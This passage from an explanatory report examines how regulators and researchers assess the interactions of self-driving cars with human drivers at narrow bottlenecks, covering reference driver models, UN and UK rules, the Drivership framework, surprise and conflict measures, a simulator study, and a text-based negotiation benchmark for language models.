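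Unlike the older model, ReD doesn't need an analyst to mark each scenario by hand. Waymo says it can also represent a driver who sees trouble coming and avoids it, which brings it closer to modeling a negotiation between drivers. The published tests cover a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming vehicle that crosses into the driver's lane, and a vehicle that turns into the driver's path without yielding. Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on the first two scenarios, and with the same settings it reproduced human behavior in the third.

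In these tests the model assumes that the other vehicle does not react to the driver, so no negotiation takes place. The researchers also supplied the relevant norm for each scenario, such as staying in lane or yielding, so the model does not work out which vehicle should yield at a junction. On a street with cars parked on both sides, nobody could say which norm to supply. Waymo mentions interactions between road users only as a possible extension of the model.

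### The "competent and careful" driver

Regulators have their own reference drivers. UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways. One annex offers two models of a "competent and careful" human driver. Authorities can use them to separate dangerous situations that such a driver could prevent, which the system must also avoid, from those the driver could not.

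In the first model, the driver notices that another car is cutting in once it strays more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the braking reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 seconds. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels about 19 m before it begins to slow. In the second model, the driver brakes gently or hard depending on how serious the threat is, and neither driver steers.

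Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in ahead and the human driver avoided a collision. The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, typically by half a second, and crashed in three. The second braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38, typically by 0.7 seconds, and never crashed, but it sometimes braked in response to small movements that a competent driver would ignore.

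Both errors matter for approval. A system could match the first model and still crash where ordinary people did not. Using the second could lead a regulator to class a crash as preventable when no human would have prevented it, and so require more than the regulation intends. Olleja and colleagues want regulators to check such models against near-crashes, and to compare the timing of braking as well as the number of crashes. This fits the requirement in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) that a reference driver should recognize a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily violent response.

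The models would not work at the example gap even with better numbers. The annex covers only a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane and revealing a slower one, and a car braking ahead. In a bottleneck without lane markings, both cars drive down the middle, so neither has a lane center to deviate from.

### Standards and laws

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must make, such as how hard a car ahead might brake or how fast an oncoming car might travel. Developers and regulators still have to choose the values. The standard helps an inspector ask whether a car at the gap allowed for a driver who brakes weakly. That assumption changes the safe distance under RSS by several meters. The standard does not cover how likely that driver was to wait.

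The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems covers much more than driving in highway lanes. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries have rejected it by then. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a validation of the technology.

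The regulation requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers have to demonstrate this with a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and a system for managing safety within the company. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo divides its own case, for example by how severe an outcome could be, who started the conflict, and whether a criterion applies to single events or to the whole record. Waymo also separates avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once a conflict exists. Choosing well at a bottleneck mostly means avoiding conflicts, and the comparison with NIEON leaves out conflict avoidance by design.

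A safety case can include any evidence its developer finds persuasive, such as tests of negotiation. Its weakness is that developers decide much of what to include. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, which presents the company's twelve criteria for releasing software, says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires self-driving vehicles to be able to travel "safely and legally". The act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, written so that the vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and improve road safety overall. The government published a draft with ten principles on 17 June 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the closing date for comments. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister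 for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of what the minister told Parliament's Transport Committee, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

The UK government decided against a numerical target. Its consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues that early fleets will be too small to show whether a car meets one, that collision data from some police forces is unreliable, and that crash statistics arrive too late for a decision made before the cars are on the road. The mileage rule supports the first argument. A fleet of 15 cars each driving 100 miles a day covers about 550,000 miles a year. If serious-injury crashes were as rare in Britain as in Waymo's benchmark, the fleet would have to drive for about 24 years without one to show that it was safer.

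The draft instead describes how a vehicle should behave. It should act in ways that others understand and communicate its intention clearly (principle 5), and it should interact safely with all road users (principle 7). These principles come closer than any crash rate to judging an encounter at the gap, but the draft does not specify how an inspector should measure them. A car that followed rule 163 exactly would satisfy the first principle, which requires compliance with the Highway Code, but would block the example street. One respondent to an earlier consultation also warned that human drivers might become more aggressive if the standard made self-driving cars too cautious.

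British officials have started adapting the framework that driving examiners use for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, and defines a competent and careful driver as one skilled enough to enter training as an examiner. An examiner would notice a car that hesitates at a gap, or one that rolls into it without making clear whether it will go.

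## Assessing the quality of the interaction

An assessor who wants to judge a fleet the way an examiner judges one driver needs a definition of good driving that covers hesitation and standoffs as well as crashes. The assessor also needs measurements that software can repeat thousands of times.

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) calls good driving behavior "Drivership" and defines it by what road users expect of each other. Seven researchers from Waymo and three American universities proposed this definition in February 2025. One of them is the anthropologist Melissa Cefkin, Vinkhuyzen's co-author.

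### What road users expect of each other

The group takes two kinds of expectation from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and adds one of its own:

- Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people will do, based on experience.
- Normative expectations are beliefs about what other people ought to do. They are mutual, since each person also believes that others expect the same of them.
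- Furtherance expectations, the group's addition, are beliefs about what drivers could do to improve road traffic.

Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* notes that people expect some drivers to be drunk but also think drivers ought to be sober. Its example of a furtherance expectation is a minor collision on a freeway. The other driver may well flee, and both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder, but taking the next exit would be safer and cause less congestion.

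Under this definition, good driving is what a driver ought to do and plausibly can do. For instance, nobody can reasonably expect a car to stop from 60 mph within 75 feet, because the best production car the group cites needs 86 feet.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues do not discuss narrow streets, but their categories apply easily to them. An oncoming driver who has met many robotaxis may expect them to give way because they usually have. That is an empirical expectation and does not entitle the driver to the gap. Most drivers would probably agree that whoever clearly reaches the gap second should wait, and that someone who has pulled in should stay there until the other car has passed. A robotaxi could also pick its opening early enough that the oncoming driver never has to slow down. Few people manage that reliably, so expecting it of a robotaxi would be a furtherance expectation.

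The definition of drivership is less useful when both cars arrive within half a second of each other. The group accepts that a society may have no settled view of what people ought to do, citing hands-free phone calls at the wheel as an example. Drivership includes only expectations that most people share, so it doesn't determine who should go first in a tie. A car still falls short of drivership if it pulls in and then sets off again just as the other driver starts to move.

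The group also separates safety-centric behavior, which directly affects the chance of an injury, from socially aware behavior, which has no clear effect on safety. Courtesy cannot make up for unsafe driving, but safe driving can count as good even if it is discourteous. A standoff at walking pace counts as socially aware behavior, so a robotaxi could block the street for a minute and arguably still be judged to have driven well.

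The same division applies in the safety case. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want engineers to study poor driving that puts nobody at risk separately from poor driving that does, and they don't treat the first kind as a safety concern on its own. This is sensible for most standoffs, but not when an ambulance is waiting in the queue behind.

How well a car seems to have handled an encounter can depend on how much of the encounter is assessed. "Micro" Drivership concerns one maneuver, and "Macro" Drivership concerns the whole chain of maneuvers by everyone involved. A robotaxi that reverses out of a gap may look clumsy if an assessor sees only that maneuver, but it may have been the only car with somewhere to go.

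### Turning expectations into measures

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues would translate the expectations into precise requirements for the car and then test them with reference models. NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, represents what people ought to do when a collision threatens. A model of the average driver, who is sometimes distracted or drunk, would represent what people actually do. For traffic rules, the group suggests combining scenario tests with monitoring on the road, and setting acceptably low limits on how often particular events occur. The group does not propose a limit for standoffs, but a developer could set one, such as one standoff of more than 30 seconds in every 5,000 narrow streets.

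The group would judge whether a car starts conflicts by measuring how much its maneuvers surprise others. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) developed such measures at Waymo in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*. A neural network trained on recorded traffic predicts a probability distribution over a vehicle's future positions. The software compares this prediction with what the vehicle did, or with a newer prediction about the same moment. One measure, Antithesis, rises only when something that seemed unlikely a moment earlier becomes likely. The researchers demonstrated the measures on two events that Waymo's cars recorded, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn.

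The simplest measure in the paper, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of what happened. Suppose the network gives a waiting robotaxi a 90% chance of staying put for the next second. If it stays, the surprisal is 0.15 bits, and if it sets off, 3.3 bits. The car in The Halting Problem that stood beside a family for 11 seconds, then moved as they stepped out, would probably have high surprisal at that moment. But a robotaxi that keeps standing at the gap, as the network predicts, has surprisal close to zero even while the other driver wonders why it is waiting.

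The measure also does not match the definition. The network learns from what drivers do, so it captures empirical expectations, while Drivership rests on normative ones. Where most people roll through stop signs, a car that stops completely could count as surprising.

*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to find the encounters worth judging. The method changes one vehicle's path in a recording and scores how much the predicted paths of the others shift. On a public set of recorded drives, fewer than 10% of the scenes involved much interaction. The scores correlated at more than 0.82 with a ranking learned from human judgments. An assessor could use them to pick out the few minutes in which a robotaxi had to interact with other road users, though they do not measure how well it did so.

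Under the Drivership proposal, Waymo would largely be judging itself. Four of the proposal's seven authors worked there, and the surprise measures and NIEON are also Waymo's. Waymo wrote its own criteria for releasing software, and internal boards help decide whether the cars meet them. A developer knows its cars best, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want the public and policymakers to help settle what people may expect. Until that happens, the company chooses which expectations to measure and what score is good enough. Outsiders can check part of the work because Waymo has released the research code behind its newer reference driver under a non-commercial license.

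### One encounter, scored seven ways

Some measures use only the positions and speeds of the vehicles, without a model of anyone's expectations. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) defines three of those below. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) uses the fourth, and *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving agents, uses the last.

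- Time to collision is how long it would take two vehicles to hit each other if both kept their speed and course. The lowest value during the encounter counts.
- Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving the place where their paths conflict and the other reaching it.
- Maximum required deceleration is the hardest braking that the vehicle going second needs in order to stop in time. At speed *v* and distance *d*, this is *v*²/(2*d*).
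- Conflict resolution time runs until the vehicles are no longer on a collision course.
- Delay imposed on others is the time that each of the other vehicles loses. The benchmark adds these losses up per vehicle, so time that one saves cannot cancel out another's loss.

Suppose the narrow part of the example street is 20 m long, with an opening at each end where a car can pull aside. A robotaxi is 10 m from its end and a human driver is 15 m from the other. Both cars are 5 m long and travel at 5 m/s. The encounter could go in three ways:

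- The robotaxi goes. It holds its speed. The driver brakes 5 m before the gap, stops in the opening after 4 seconds and enters one second after the robotaxi has come out.
- The robotaxi hesitates. It brakes gently and stops in its opening after 4 seconds, but keeps to the middle of the road until the last moment. The driver is unsure what this means and also stops, after 6 seconds. Both wait until the driver finally goes at 12 seconds. The robotaxi enters 3 seconds after the driver has come out.
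- The robotaxi yields clearly. It brakes in exactly the same way but moves toward the curb from the start. The driver keeps going, and the robotaxi enters one second after the driver has come out.

Cars that have stopped speed up again at 2 m/s², and the delays are relative to an empty street.

| Measure | Robotaxi goes | Robotaxi hesitates | Robotaxi yields clearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest time to collision | 2.0 s | 4.5 s | 3.0 s |
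| Post-encroachment time | 1 s | 3 s | 1 s |
| Braking the driver needs | 2.5 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² | None |
| Conflict resolution time | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Time until the order is clear | 4 s | 12 s | 4 s |
| Driver's delay | 6.3 s | 10.3 s | None |
| Robotaxi's delay | None | 20.5 s | 8.3 s |

The hesitating robotaxi scores best on time to collision and post-encroachment time, the two most widely used measures, although it delays both cars the longest. Both scores improve with distance, so two cars that stop far apart score well. Tuning a planner to improve these scores would produce more standoffs.

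Conflict resolution time doesn't distinguish the three cases, because a car that has stopped out of the way is no longer on a collision course, even if neither driver knows who goes next. The measure in the fifth row instead runs until one car is out of the way and the other is moving. The uncertainty that Yang and colleagues tracked in their Tsinghua game is a finer version of the same idea, as long as the estimate includes the possibility that neither car goes.

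The delay results also conflict. The two cars lose the least time in total if the robotaxi goes first, 6.3 seconds against 8.3 if it yields clearly, but the other car's driver then bears the whole delay. *VehicleArena*'s way of counting delay shows this. However, it includes only vehicles that finish their trip, so a driver stuck in a standoff until the end of the run would add nothing to the total and would show up only as a missing arrival in a separate count.

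Siebinga and colleagues measured how long two drivers take to settle who goes first. Nine pairs of drivers controlled only their speed in a top-down simulator where two lanes merged and neither driver had right-of-way. The pairs took longest when neither car had a head start. Five of the 90 trials with equal starts ended in a collision, compared with 23 of the 900 others. Drivers settled the order sooner when one car was ahead than when one was faster, which fits the working rule that the second to arrive waits.

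Recordings of real self-driving cars show the same disagreement between measures. Rahmani and colleagues examined about 2,600 encounters at all-way stops, using data published by Waymo and by Lyft, a ride-hailing company that was then developing its own self-driving cars. Judged by post-encroachment time, the self-driving cars were more careful than human drivers. When a Waymo crossed a human driver's path second, this time averaged 5.3 seconds, compared with 4.1 between two human drivers. For Lyft's cars it was 7.4 seconds, compared with 4.7.

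When the self-driving car went first, though, the human driver crossing after it needed to brake harder than one crossing after another human driver, at 0.69 m/s² instead of 0.53 with Waymo and 0.88 instead of 0.61 with Lyft. Rahmani and colleagues think that people may have slowed late because they were unsure whether the car was going. All of this braking is gentle, so it is better evidence of confusion than of danger. The recordings predate the more assertive driving that Waymo introduced in 2025.

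### Asking the other driver

Positions and speeds can't show whether the driver found the robotaxi confusing. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, a group at Delft University of Technology, argue that developers should also ask the people their cars meet. Their framework has four parts, and they recommend taking at least one measurement from each:

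- Interaction effect is how the encounter leaves the driver feeling, for example how safe.
- Interaction perception is whether the driver can understand and predict the car.
- Interaction effort is how much attention the encounter demands.
- Interaction ability is how well the car does its own job, such as merging without a collision.

They tried the framework on the planner that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2016. Twenty people, in ten pairs, wore virtual reality headsets and drove on a highway with a merging lane. Each completed 40 trials, half against the other participant and half against the planner, sometimes merging and sometimes already on the highway. Everyone believed that the other participant was always driving the other car. The cars had different colors so participants could comment on them separately afterward. Participants used buttons on the steering wheel to report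 how safe they felt throughout, and the headsets recorded where they looked.

The planner did about as well as a person by the usual measures. Collisions occurred in roughly 3% of trials with the planner and 1% of trials between two people, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 14 collisions in all, the study could not have detected a moderate difference in safety.

The other measurements favored the human drivers. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the planner's car, whichever lane they were in, and less often felt safe by the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colors behaved differently. One wrote that the green car, which the planner drove, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others called the planner's cars reckless or unpredictable.

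These 13 people also changed how they drove. Seven became more careful around the cars they distrusted, and five acted first, for instance by speeding up to get in front. One said the color was enough to make them overtake before the car did anything odd. Drivers can recognize a robotaxi just as easily, so a fleet's reputation may affect how they treat its cars, whatever the software does in a particular encounter.

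The study has several weaknesses. The simulator had no mirrors, and turning one's head in a heavy headset is tiring, which may have affected where people looked. Longer looks may reflect mild curiosity rather than extra effort. The questionnaire asked directly about cars of different colors, which may have prompted people to remember differences. Most participants were students or researchers at Delft who already knew about self-driving cars. Scarì and colleagues had changed the planner's model of the car and retuned it for the new setting, so some of the clumsiness may come from their changes rather than the original design.

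### A benchmark with hidden intent

A questionnaire is too slow for testing every software update. Kumar (2026), in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, offers an automated test of one part of the problem, which is working out what another road user intends and acting on it. The test is for language models and runs entirely in text. Every half second of simulated time, the model receives a description of where everyone is and how they have been moving, and replies with an acceleration and a maneuver such as proceeding or yielding. The simulator picks the other road user's intent at the start of each episode and never reveals it. There are three scenarios:

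- At a T-junction, the other car either drives through or brakes to let the tested car go. This is the game of chicken again.
- At a crossing, a pedestrian either steps into the road or only lurches toward it and stops.
- At a merge, a car in the destination lane either makes room or does not.

A test like this is worthless if a car can pass it by always behaving the same way. Kumar therefore requires that a short scripted "expert", which reacts to the other road user, beats every fixed policy, including always going and always stopping, in every scenario. Software checks this after each change to the benchmark. An episode counts as a success only if the tested car reaches its goal without a collision, so a car that always stops scores zero.

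Kumar first tried to make the scenarios harder by adding random noise to the other car's movements, but a model that watches for several turns can average the noise out. The harder versions of the junction scenario instead make the evidence about whether the other car will yield late or false. In one, the other car behaves the same whether or not it will yield, until the tested car is close. In the other, a car that intends to go first brakes lightly, as if yielding, and then drives on as soon as the tested car moves. The safe approach is to creep forward and wait until the other car has stopped.

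Kumar ran six language models through 200 episodes of each scenario. The table gives the share of successes.

| Policy | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
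| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Always proceed | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Scripted expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best model averaged 0.68, only modestly above the 0.58 of a car that ignores everybody. Three of the six models scored below 0.58, and none matched that car at the merge. The expert scored perfectly, but in a separate run it succeeded in only 89% of junction episodes and collided in the rest, so the strongest models may already equal it at the junction.

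DeepSeek, the best model at the junction, was the worst with pedestrians, mostly because it stopped for a feint and never started again. It ran out of time in 65% of those episodes. Mistral Small chose the right maneuver for the other car's intent 92% of the time at the junction but got through in only 58% of episodes, so reading the other driver correctly was not enough. In the hardest version, with the false braking, Qwen fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and DeepSeek from 0.90 to 0.60, while Gemini stayed near 1.00, apparently because it waited for the other car to commit.

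The simulated drivers are also cruder than real ones. A tested car that always stopped was still in a collision in 52% of junction episodes, which suggests that simulated drivers who have decided to go do not brake even for a stationary vehicle in their path, whereas most people would. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so we can infer little from their scores about the strongest models of late 2026.

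Neither study had people interact with a real self-driving car. The Delft participants encountered a research planner at highway speeds in a simulator, where a crash had no consequences for them. Kumar's language models were given everyone's position and speed as text, while a robotaxi has to work these out from its sensors. Neither study tested a robotaxi company's software, so the results do not show how often robotaxis confuse the drivers around them, or whether a better score would mean fewer blocked streets. Both also left out the case where one of the cars at a bottleneck may have to back up.
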